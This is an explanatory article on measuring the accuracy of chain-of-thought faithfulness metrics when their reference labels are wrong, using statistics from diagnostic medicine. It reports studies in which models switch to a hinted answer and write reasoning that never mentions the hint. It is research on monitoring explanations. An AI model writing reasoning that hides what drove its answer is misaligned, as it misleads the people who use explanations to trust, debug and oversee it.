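# Testing Faithfulness Metrics Against Imperfect Labels: The Bias in Measured Accuracy, Its Correction and Its Bounds

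## Faithfulness metrics and the labels used to test them

A faithfulness metric is a procedure for judging whether an explanation of a language model's answer reflects how the model reached that answer. People use the explanations that models write to decide whether to trust an answer, to find the source of an error or to watch for misbehavior, and an unfaithful explanation is of little use for these purposes. To test a metric, researchers run it on explanations already labeled faithful or unfaithful and count how often its results match the labels. The labels are sometimes wrong, so the measured accuracy generally differs from the metric's true accuracy.

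Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definition of faithfulness that most later work cites. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. For example, a judge who reads a persuasive account of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend may act on reasons that played no part in the rating.

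Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give a small example. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an algebra question, and it chose option E. They asked again with a remark from the user suggesting option B, which was correct. This time the model wrote a tidy derivation of B that never mentioned the remark. A teacher would accept the derivation. But the model had answered differently without the remark, so the written steps probably leave out something that mattered. ("Probably", because the model picks its words partly at random and might have reached B on a second try anyway.)

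The definition does not settle exactly what an explanation claims about the model or which comparisons should test that claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this is why two reasonable criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### The main kinds of metric

Most recent metrics deal with chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. One family of metrics damages that reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the common versions, which cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake and let the model continue from there, or replace the whole text with dots. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24%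 of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The changed answer suggests that the model was using the reasoning at least in part. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have settled on it before writing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also reworded the reasoning, and in that test a changed answer is the bad sign, since it suggests that the phrasing carried hidden information. Overall, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

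A later metric in this family produces a number. It deletes each of the T steps in turn and averages the effect on the probability of the model's final answer:

score = (1/T) × Σ | P(answer given all steps) − P(answer given all steps except step i) |

A high score means that the answer depends on the stated steps, and the designers of the metric read that as faithfulness.

The hint test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) put a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" before the question, always naming an option that the model had not chosen without the hint. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, and a second model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. If it did not, the test labeled the explanation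 unfaithful. This happened in at least 80% of the switched cases in every setting they tried, although Zaman and Srivastava dispute that failing to mention a hint proves an explanation unfaithful.

Counterfactual edits work similarly, but the change to the question does not point to a particular answer. The researcher inserts a word into the question, such as an adjective before a noun. If the model's answer changes and its explanation does not mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this as a widely used test for free-text explanations and reports the objection that it measures only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

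Another model can also judge faithfulness from the text alone. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the question, the answer options and the full reasoning, and had it return an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. Other metrics use the internal activity of the model being tested. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, removes them, and measures how far the probability of the answer drops.

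### Where the labels come from

None of these metrics can be checked against a model's actual reasoning, because nobody can observe it. A model produces an answer through billions of arithmetic operations, and no accepted method turns those operations into a list of reasons. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names the unobservable reasoning path as the first obstacle to judging any single explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued that if people understood a model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations.

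Researchers therefore use a stand-in for the truth, called a reference standard in diagnostic medicine. They use four kinds for faithfulness.

The most direct source of labels is human judgment. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts in language-model reasoning read more than 1,000 chains of thought that four models had written for questions on logic, general fact, mathematics and biology. The experts looked for reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen, and for steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. They labeled the chains separately, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to this method because they think human judgment measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

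Researchers can also induce unfaithfulness deliberately. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint toward the right answer, and labeled the new reasoning unfaithful if the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They took the faithful examples from problems the model had solved without help. For Llama-3.1-8B, this produced 185 unfaithful and 428 faithful chains. The procedure is nearly the same as the hint test described above, which shows that the same kind of test can be evaluated as a metric in one study and used to produce labels in another.

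A third approach edits the facts stored in a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, start from questions like "Is Paris the capital of France?" They edit one copy of a model to replace Paris with Berlin as the capital, and another copy to replace it with London. Both copies should now answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. The labels follow from the edits, so no one has to interpret the model's prose, but they do depend on the edits having worked.

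The cheapest labels come from software. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 chains of thought in which a model had changed its answer to match a hint, and used three classifiers to label whether each chain acknowledged the hint. The first was a list of 38 text patterns. The second, the "pipeline", used the same patterns and passed whatever they missed to a panel of three language models. The third was a single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was used to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer; running it on the whole set cost $48.99. The three classifiers labeled 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the chains faithful, respectively. If each chain has one right label, at least two of the classifiers are wrong on some chains.

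### The two-by-two table

However the labels were obtained, researchers compare them with the metric's results using four counts. Here "positive" means unfaithful, as in *FaithCoT-Bench*, which codes unfaithful chains as 1. This follows medical usage, where a positive result means that the test detected the problem.

We can fill in the table with Young's data on the 2,034 cases in which the hint appealed to someone's opinion. We treat the pipeline as the metric under test and Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts as the labels.

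| | Labels: unfaithful | Labels: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: unfaithful | a = 54 | b = 2 | g = a + b = 56 |
| Metric: faithful | c = 883 | d = 1,095 | h = c + d = 1,978 |
| Total | e = a + c = 937 | f = b + d = 1,097 | N = 2,034 |

Cell a contains the explanations that both the metric and the labels mark as unfaithful, b those that only the metric marks, c those that only the labels mark, and d those that neither marks.

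Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful explanations that a metric flags, and specificity is the share of faithful explanations that it passes. If we treat the labels as correct, the table gives an apparent sensitivity of a/e and an apparent specificity of d/f. Here they are 5.8% and 99.8%, so the pipeline appears to miss nearly all unfaithful reasoning.

Suppose the roles are exchanged, so that the pipeline's verdicts are treated as the true labels and Sonnet's are tested against them. Every chain keeps the same two verdicts, but cells b and c trade places. Sonnet's apparent sensitivity is then 54/56, or 96.4%, and its apparent specificity is 1,095/1,978, or 55.4%.

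A metric's true sensitivity is the share of truly unfaithful explanations that it flags, and its true specificity is the share of truly faithful explanations that it passes. No one can compute these directly, because the table doesn't record whether each explanation is truly faithful. The labels also have a true sensitivity and specificity. Subtracting each from one gives the label error rates, which are the share of truly unfaithful explanations that the labels pass and the share of truly faithful ones that they flag.

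Prevalence is the share of explanations in the test set that are truly unfaithful. It can make a bad metric look accurate. In the release of *FaithCoT-Bench* that Angdembay and colleagues analyzed, the annotators' codes mark 340 of 1,303 chains (26%) as unfaithful. A metric that labeled every chain faithful would match 74% of those labels.

Youden's index, J, avoids this problem. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The metric that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so J is 0. A metric that flags 30% of explanations at random has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is again 0. A perfect metric has a J of 1. J is negative when a metric flags faithful explanations at a higher rate than unfaithful ones, and such a metric would do better if its verdicts were reversed.

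### From scores to verdicts

Many metrics return a number, but the table records only yes or no, so a researcher has to choose a threshold. With GPT-4o-mini's score from 0 to 100, a researcher might flag every explanation that scores 50 or above as unfaithful. Lowering the threshold to 30 can only add flagged explanations. Some of the additions will be unfaithful, which raises sensitivity, and some will be faithful, which lowers specificity. Each threshold therefore gives its own table, and a sensitivity reported without its threshold means little. When lower scores indicate unfaithfulness, as with the step-deletion score above, the researcher flags the explanations below the threshold instead.

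The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the metric rates a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. Against the human labels of *FaithCoT-Bench*, Angdembay and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.782 for the GPT-4o-mini judge. The step-deletion score, read as its designers intended, had an AUROC of 0.349, clearly worse than chance. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work the answer out again when a step is missing, so faithful reasoning gets a low score. These AUROCs are also apparent figures, because they measure how well each metric ranks explanations by the annotators' labels and would change if the labels changed.

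Reducing a score to a yes or no discards information, sometimes nearly all of it. In *Causal Lens*, Zaman and Srivastava used each metric to score one faithful and one unfaithful explanation for the same answer, and counted how often the faithful one got the strictly higher score. On simple factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots succeeded in 82.4% of pairs when it used the change in the answer's probability, but in 0.8% when it recorded only whether the answer had changed. The yes-or-no version is bound to produce many ties, which count as failures.

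### Conditional independence

A metric and a set of labels will tend to agree if both track the truth to some degree. For measuring accuracy, it matters whether they also share mistakes. They are conditionally independent if the metric's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors among truly unfaithful explanations and, separately, among truly faithful ones.

Suppose that, out of 100 truly unfaithful explanations, a metric misses 20 and the labels miss 10. Under conditional independence, about 2 explanations would be missed by both (20% of 10). But if the metric is a model judge, the labels come from human readers, and both mistake smooth writing for faithfulness, the metric might miss all 10 of the explanations that the labels miss. Those 10 would land in cell d, where they can't be told apart from explanations that the metric rightly passed.

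## How wrong labels change a metric's measured accuracy

When a metric and its labels make unrelated mistakes, the metric's expected measured accuracy depends on five numbers: the metric's true sensitivity and specificity, the labels' true sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence of unfaithful explanations. Researchers rarely know any of these numbers, so we will make up true values to see how far the measured values are from them. We will treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, as does *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful chains of thought.

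### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 explanations, of which 300 are unfaithful and 700 are faithful. The metric has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80, and the labels have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. Medical reference labels can have similar error rates. Sherwin (2022) addressed patient mislabeling in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* because of a study that tested a brain scan for one form of dementia against clinical criteria. Earlier validation work had estimated the criteria's sensitivity at 0.83 and specificity at 0.95.

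The labels flag 255 (85%) of the 300 unfaithful explanations and miss 45. They also flag 35 (5%) of the 700 faithful ones and pass 665. That makes 290 positive labels and 710 negative ones. The prevalence according to the labels is therefore 29%, close to the true 30%, even though 80 labels are wrong, because the 45 misses and 35 false alarms nearly cancel.

Under conditional independence, the metric flags 80% of the unfaithful explanations and 20% of the faithful ones, regardless of whether their labels are correct.

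| Truth | Label | Explanations | Metric flags | Metric passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | 255 | 204 | 51 |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | 35 | 7 | 28 |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Faithful | Faithful | 665 | 133 | 532 |

The researcher cannot see the "Truth" column, so the rows that share a label run together:

| | Labels: unfaithful | Labels: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
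| Metric: unfaithful | a = 211 | b = 169 | 380 |
| Metric: faithful | c = 79 | d = 541 | 620 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The apparent sensitivity is 211/290, or 0.728, and the apparent specificity is 541/710, or 0.762. The true value of both is 0.80. Of the metric's 79 apparent misses, 28 are faithful explanations that were wrongly labeled unfaithful and that the metric correctly passed. Of its 169 apparent false alarms, 36 are unfaithful explanations that were wrongly labeled faithful and that the metric correctly flagged.

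These are expected counts, and the counts in a real sample would vary around them. A larger sample reduces this variation but not the bias. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated studies of between 50 and 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 30%. In one set of simulations, the new test had a true sensitivity of 0.80, and the reference standard had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The measured sensitivity was more than 0.1 too low at every study size.

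### The general formulas

The same steps work for any values. Let p be the prevalence, SeM and SpM the metric's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeL and SpL those of the labels. The positive labels fall on two groups of explanations: unfaithful ones, which make up a share p × SeL of the test set, and faithful ones, which make up (1 − p) × (1 − SpL). The metric flags a share SeM of the unfaithful ones and 1 − SpM of the faithful ones. Dividing what it flags by the total gives

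apparent sensitivity = [p × SeL × SeM + (1 − p)(1 − SpL)(1 − SpM)] / [p × SeL + (1 − p)(1 − SpL)]

and the same reasoning for the negative labels gives

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × SpL × SpM + p(1 − SeL)(1 − SeM)] / [(1 − p) × SpL + p(1 − SeL)]

Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, derived these quantities and called them co-positivity and co-negativity. Sherwin derived them again from patient counts and found that the two versions match. Researchers who know the labels' rates can also invert the formulas to recover the metric's true rates.

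A shorter form makes the bias easier to see. The positive predictive value of the labels, or PPV, is the share of positive labels that are right. In the example it is 255/290, or 0.879. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the share of negative labels that are right, here 665/710, or 0.937. Apparent sensitivity is then PPV × SeM + (1 − PPV)(1 − SpM), an average over the explanations that the labels rightly and wrongly flagged. Rearranging, with J for the metric's true Youden's index, we get

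apparent sensitivity = SeM − (1 − PPV) × J

apparent specificity = SpM − (1 − NPV) × J

The metric in the example has a J of 0.60. Its measured sensitivity falls by 0.121 × 0.60 = 0.072 and its measured specificity by 0.063 × 0.60 = 0.038, which matches the table.

Only wrong positive labels can distort the apparent sensitivity. If labels miss half of all unfaithful explanations but never flag a faithful one, the metric's apparent sensitivity is exactly right at 0.80, because every positive label is correct, while its apparent specificity drops to 0.69. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, write that researchers who ignore the reference standard's false positives overestimate the new test's false negative rate, and those who ignore its false negatives overestimate the new test's false positive rate. Their example is computer diagnosis, which looks less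 accurate than it is when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

The loss is also proportional to J, so better metrics lose more. A metric that guesses at random has a J of 0 and loses nothing. A perfect metric, tested against the labels in our example, would show a sensitivity of 0.879 and a specificity of 0.937, and its designers could mistake the label errors for faults in the metric.

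### When unfaithful explanations are rare

If the prevalence falls to 5% while the metric and the labels' error rates stay the same, 100 of every 2,000 explanations are unfaithful and 1,900 are faithful. The labels flag 85 of the unfaithful explanations and 95 of the faithful ones, so more than half of the 180 positive labels are wrong. The metric flags 68 of the 85 and 19 of the 95, for an apparent sensitivity of 87/180, or 0.483. The metric misses a fifth of unfaithful explanations, but a reader would conclude from this figure that it misses about half.

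The apparent specificity hardly suffers. There are 1,820 negative labels and only 15 of them are wrong, so it comes to 1,447/1,820, or 0.795.

False positive labels are a serious problem here because the labels' 5% error rate applies to a large pool of faithful explanations, and too few explanations are unfaithful for correct positive labels to outnumber the false ones. For 90% of the positive labels to be right at this prevalence, label specificity would have to be about 0.995 rather than 0.95. The labels also make the rate of unfaithfulness appear to be 9% when it is 5%.

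With the same metric and labels throughout, the measured figures change with prevalence as follows:

| Prevalence | PPV of labels | NPV of labels | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.147 | 0.998 | 0.288 | 0.799 | 0.087 |
| 5% | 0.472 | 0.992 | 0.483 | 0.795 | 0.278 |
| 10% | 0.654 | 0.983 | 0.592 | 0.790 | 0.382 |
| 30% | 0.879 | 0.937 | 0.728 | 0.762 | 0.490 |
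| 50% | 0.944 | 0.864 | 0.767 | 0.718 | 0.485 |
| 80% | 0.986 | 0.613 | 0.791 | 0.568 | 0.359 |
| 95% | 0.997 | 0.250 | 0.798 | 0.350 | 0.148 |

Sensitivity, specificity and J are independent of prevalence only when the reference standard is perfect, as Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. Textbooks recommend these measures partly because of that independence. Foody simulated a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and tested it against standards that were wrong on 2%, 10% or 18% of cases. When the standard was wrong on 10% of cases and prevalence was 10%, the apparent sensitivity was 90/180, or 0.50.

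Even very good labels can distort measured accuracy. With Foody's best standard, which has 2% errors, and a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives a measured sensitivity of 0.40 when the true sensitivity is 0.80. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned pathologists that a highly accurate standard could still cause considerable distortion, and that few of them appreciated this.

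Hui and Walter's data show the effect clearly. Two groups of people were given both the standard Mantoux skin test for tuberculosis and the newer Tine test. In a school district, where the disease was rare, the Tine test agreed with 14 of 18 Mantoux positives, an apparent sensitivity of 78%. In a state sanatorium, where most people had the disease, it agreed with 887 of 918 Mantoux positives, or 97%. The sanatorium figure was close to the truth, since the Tine test missed about 3% of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture. Chance may explain part of the school's low figure because the sample of 18 is small, but the formula predicts a drop of about this size.

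Specificity, by contrast, was lower in the sanatorium. Among people who tested negative on the Mantoux test, the Tine test was also negative for 98% in the school district and 91% in the sanatorium.

Greenberg and Jekel, who collected the school data, proposed in 1969 that researchers estimate a test's specificity in a population where the disease is rare and its sensitivity in one where the disease is common. When Hui and Walter tried this, the results were within 0.3 percentage points of those from a model that allowed for errors in both tests. A researcher could do the same with two sets of explanations, one mostly faithful and one mostly unfaithful, but only if the metric is equally accurate on both sets.

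### How much J shrinks

Adding the two short formulas and subtracting one gives a single expression for the overall damage:

apparent J = J × (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the running example, the factor is 0.879 + 0.937 − 1 = 0.816, so a true J of 0.60 is measured as 0.49. At a prevalence of 5%, the factor is 0.464 and the same true J is measured as 0.28.

The factor can't exceed 1, because PPV and NPV can't. Its sign depends only on the labels. If q is the share of explanations that the labels flag, a little algebra turns the factor into

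PPV + NPV − 1 = p(1 − p) × (SeL + SpL − 1) / [q(1 − q)]

As long as both faithful and unfaithful explanations are present, everything on the right is positive except possibly the labels' own Youden's index. The factor is therefore positive when the labels do better than chance, however rare unfaithfulness is. It is zero when the labels carry no information, and every metric tested against them then has an expected J of zero. It is negative when the labels are worse than chance, which makes good metrics appear to do worse than chance too.

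Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the same identity for the balanced error rate, which is the average of a classifier's two error rates and equals (1 − J)/2. They credit Blum and Mitchell with an earlier proof for the case considered here, where each class has its own fixed rate of wrong labels. Menon and colleagues wanted to train classifiers on bad labels, so it mattered to them that the factor does not depend on the classifier. J shrinks in the same proportion for every classifier, so the best classifier on the wrong labels is also the best on the right labels.

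A study can therefore rank several faithfulness metrics correctly by J without knowing how often its labels are wrong, provided that each metric's errors are independent of the labels' errors. This does not hold for metrics from different studies, where the labels and the prevalence differ, or for plain accuracy. Suppose we test two metrics on the 1,000 explanations of the running example. Metric A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, and metric B has 0.64 and 0.85. A's true accuracy is 79.5% and B's is 78.7%, but measured against the labels, A scores 74.2% and B scores 75.0%, which reverses their order. Measured J still ranks A above B, at 0.53 to 0.40.

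Training a detector on wrong labels requires extra care because training programs usually replace the count of errors with a smoother penalty that is easier to minimize. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, showed that many common penalties, including the one in logistic regression, add further terms to the identity. These terms vary from one detector to another, so training may produce a detector that would not be the best under correct labels. The terms reduce to a constant if the penalties for a score and for its negative always add up to the same amount.

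### AUROC and scores below chance

The AUROC shrinks by the same factor. Let A be the true AUROC. If we draw one explanation at random from those with positive labels and one from those with negative labels, there are three possibilities.

- Both labels are right, with probability PPV × NPV. The metric then rates the first explanation as more suspicious with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV). The pair is the wrong way round, and the probability is 1 − A.
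- One label is right and the other is wrong. The two explanations are then both unfaithful or both faithful, so the metric has nothing to separate and the probability is 0.5.

Weighting these cases and simplifying gives

apparent AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

With the labels of the running example, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.79, or as 0.66 if the prevalence were 5%. Menon and colleagues reached the same result by averaging the balanced error over thresholds. The AUROC result needs a stronger assumption than the result for J at a single threshold, because the whole distribution of scores has to be unrelated to the labels' mistakes within each class.

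In *FaithCoT-Bench*, the annotators marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of the chains with right answers. Angdembay and colleagues found that the GPT-4o-mini judge had an AUROC of 0.679 on the wrong answers and 0.830 on the right ones. We can use the formula to check whether label errors could have produced this gap. If the annotators had the error rates of our example, the factor would be about 0.81 for wrong answers and 0.65 for right ones, so a judge that was equally good on both would look worse on the right answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the opposite, so independent errors at these rates would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. The judge probably does work better on right answers, and in that case Greenberg and Jekel's method would give misleading results for it.

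Independent label errors move every metric's measured accuracy toward chance, but not past it as long as the factor is positive, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change a number's sign. The step-deletion score had an AUROC of 0.349 against the same annotators (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), so sampling error is unlikely to explain why it fell below 0.5. If the annotators did better than chance and their errors were independent of the score's, the true AUROC must be even further below 0.5.

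Such a result could also arise if the annotators were worse than chance, which seems unlikely for experts, or if their mistakes were related to the score. Angdembay and colleagues also tested the score on their hint-based labels, which involved no annotators. It was again below chance, at 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They do not count this as fully independent evidence, because the faithful examples in that set all came from problems the model had solved unaided, where they would expect low scores anyway.

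## The case for reporting agreement only

The simplest response to imperfect labels is to keep the measured figures but call them positive and negative agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. Positive agreement is the share of label-positive explanations that the metric flags, and negative agreement is the share of label-negative explanations that it passes. For the metric in the running example, these are 211/290 (72.8%) and 541/710 (76.2%). Researchers who take this view don't correct the figures for label errors, and report them only as a measure of how often two fallible procedures gave the same result, not how often either was right.

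Medicine has the most developed version of this view. The maker of a new diagnostic test often has only an older, fallible test to compare it with. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, recommends in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that these makers report the two-by-two table, a description of the comparison method, and both agreement figures with confidence intervals. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evidence for laboratory tests, also favors the agreement terms when there is no gold standard.

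### The FDA's reasons

Two tests can agree and both be wrong. The FDA illustrates this with an invented study of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and the older one agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong on 7 of those. Positive agreement is 40/44, or 90.9%, while the new test's true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%. Positive agreement is higher than sensitivity here because the older test also misses six of the seven patients that the new test misses. If the two tests' errors had been unrelated, it would have been lower.

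Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because it may mean either that the new test is inaccurate or that it is better than the old one. The FDA sees no statistical way to tell which explanation is correct.

A correction would need assumptions that are hard to check. The FDA warns that different statistical models can fit the same results equally well and still give very different accuracies. The 2003 draft of its guidance singled out the assumption of conditional independence as doubtful, because makers often design a new test to measure the same substance as the old one. The same doubt arises when researchers test one model judge against another's verdicts.

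Publishing the uncorrected table also lets readers apply a correction later, if someone establishes the labels' error rates. They would need the four counts to do this, and a corrected sensitivity published on its own doesn't include them.

The FDA allows the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" when a test is compared with a "reference standard", even an imperfect one. It defines a reference standard as the best method available in the opinion and practice of the medical community. The draft had required a "perfect standard" with a negligible risk of error. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, objects that the final wording lets researchers present agreement as accuracy, since the best available method is rarely perfect. The difference between the two wordings matters little for faithfulness, because researchers have not settled on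 a best available method.

Researchers also have to state which method they are using as the reference. For the hints in Young's data that appealed to someone's opinion, swapping the roles of the pipeline and Sonnet changed positive agreement from 5.8% to 96.4%.

Researchers also need to report both positive and negative agreement. In another of the FDA's examples, two tests each agree with an older test on 552 of 572 patients, but their positive agreement is 67.8% and 97.6%. The FDA therefore discourages relying on overall agreement alone, or on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. When Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods on the human labels of *FaithCoT-Bench*, their main table gave only F1, which is an average of sensitivity and the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful. Readers can't calculate positive and negative agreement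 from F1 alone.

### Which rankings survive

A developer choosing between metrics may only need to know which is better. Under conditional independence, wrong labels shrink every metric's J by the same factor, so metrics scored on the same labels keep their true order. Measured J is positive agreement plus negative agreement minus one, so these two figures are enough to rank the metrics correctly, even though neither is an accuracy.

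Positive agreement alone can rank metrics in the wrong order. Suppose we test two metrics on the 1,000 explanations of the running example. Metric C has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. Metric D is worse on both, with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.50, yet its positive agreement is 74.6%, against 72.8% for C. This happens because 35 faithful explanations are mislabeled as unfaithful. D flags half of these and C flags a fifth, and each flag counts as agreement with the label. At a prevalence of 5%, where a larger share of the positive labels is wrong, positive agreement is 63.2% for D and 48.3% for C.

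*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in radiation detection. The task is to tell neutrons from gamma rays, but the reactions that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays, so as many as half of the "neutron" examples could be wrong. Each measured error rate then mixes both true error rates, which also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose a team using the labels of the running example sets its threshold to get a negative agreement of 95%. If the metric's true J at that threshold is 0.60, its true specificity is about 98.8%. The threshold is stricter than the team intended, so the metric misses more unfaithful explanations.

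Menon and colleagues proved that equally weighted sums of the two error rates are the only weighted sums whose measured values always have a straight-line relation to their true values. These sums rank metrics exactly as J does. Overall agreement also keeps the true order when the labels are wrong equally often on faithful and unfaithful explanations.

But label errors can reverse a ranking by F1. At a prevalence of 5%, a metric with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 has a true F1 of 0.32, and one with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.94 has a true F1 of 0.38. Scored on the labels of the running example, they get 0.29 and 0.28, so the first metric ranks slightly higher even though its true F1 is lower.

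The ranking by J can also fail if the labels are wrong more often on some explanations than on others of the same class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that, under certain conditions on where the errors fall, the detector with the best measured AUROC is still the best one. The balanced error rate has no such general guarantee, so J has none either.

Zaman and Srivastava provide some evidence on how stable rankings of faithfulness metrics are in practice. They repeated their test with a second way of editing the model, which rewrote its weights instead of putting the new facts in the prompt. The metrics scored lower on average, but their scores under the two methods had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence of stable rankings than they seem, because two metrics scored near zero both times and probably account for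 much of the correlation. On factual questions, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly under the first method, more than any other metric, but only 45.9% under the second, behind at least three metrics that it had beaten. The new edits changed the model as well as the labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the labels.

Ranking models by their rate of unfaithfulness also requires the labels to have the same error rates on every model. Young found that Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models for faithfulness under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. If both classifiers beat chance and their error rates did not vary between models, they would rank the models in the same order, apart from sampling error. Probably at least one of the two errs more on some models than on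 others. Young attributes the disagreement to the classifiers measuring related but different things.

### What agreement figures leave out

Agreement figures can't show that a metric is more accurate than its labels. A perfect metric would lose points wherever the labels were wrong, while a metric that copied every label, mistakes included, would score 100% on both figures. In the running example, a metric with a true J of 0.90 would have a measured J of 0.73 against labels whose own true J is 0.80.

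Obradović considers this a serious limitation of conventional studies, and the FDA acknowledges it. In the agency's 220-patient example, the new test has better sensitivity (86.3% against 78.4%) and specificity (99.4% against 97.6%) than the old one, but comparing the two tests' results doesn't reveal this. This matters for faithfulness because researchers may hope to replace cheap labels with a better metric, and they can't tell from agreement with those labels when they have succeeded.

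Readers also cannot compare agreement figures from test sets with different prevalence. The FDA multiplied the number of healthy patients in its example by four and changed nothing else, which lowered prevalence from 23.2% to 7%. Positive agreement fell from 90.9% to 76.8%, while overall agreement rose from 95.9% to 97.5%. A reader who looked only at overall agreement would have thought the test had improved.

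Sets of explanations can differ even more than this. Shen and colleagues labeled 20% of the chains unfaithful for familiar kinds of biology questions and 74% for unfamiliar kinds. If their labels had the error rates of the running example, a metric with a constant sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would have a positive agreement of 68% on the familiar questions and 79% on the unfamiliar ones. Its negative agreement would be 78% on the familiar questions and 50% on the unfamiliar ones. A researcher could easily mistake these differences for a real change in the metric.

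### Rechecking only the disagreements

An obvious remedy is to recheck the cases where the metric and the labels disagree, and correct any labels that are wrong. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution. Suppose a perfect judge reviews all 248 disagreements in the running example. Of the 169 explanations that only the metric flagged, 36 are truly unfaithful, so they move to cell a. Of the 79 that only the labels flagged, 28 are truly faithful, so they move to cell d.

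| | Revised labels: unfaithful | Revised labels: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Metric: unfaithful | 247 | 133 |
| Metric: faithful | 51 | 569 |

The sensitivity is now 247/298, or 0.829, and the specificity is 569/702, or 0.811. Both are above their true value of 0.80 because the judge never saw the 16 explanations that the metric and the labels both got wrong, 7 in cell a and 9 in cell d. These still count as successes for the metric.

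These figures are still closer to the truth than the original 0.728 and 0.762. The improvement is much larger at a prevalence of 5%, where the recheck raises the measured sensitivity from 0.483 to 0.853. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derived exact formulas for the method and were surprised to find it preferable to the alternatives in some scenarios.

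But the procedure can only raise agreement, no matter who does the rechecking. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. If we settle the 248 disagreements by coin flips, the metric's apparent sensitivity and specificity become 0.882 and 0.873, both higher than the perfect judge's figures. A high result after rechecking may therefore reflect a poor judge.

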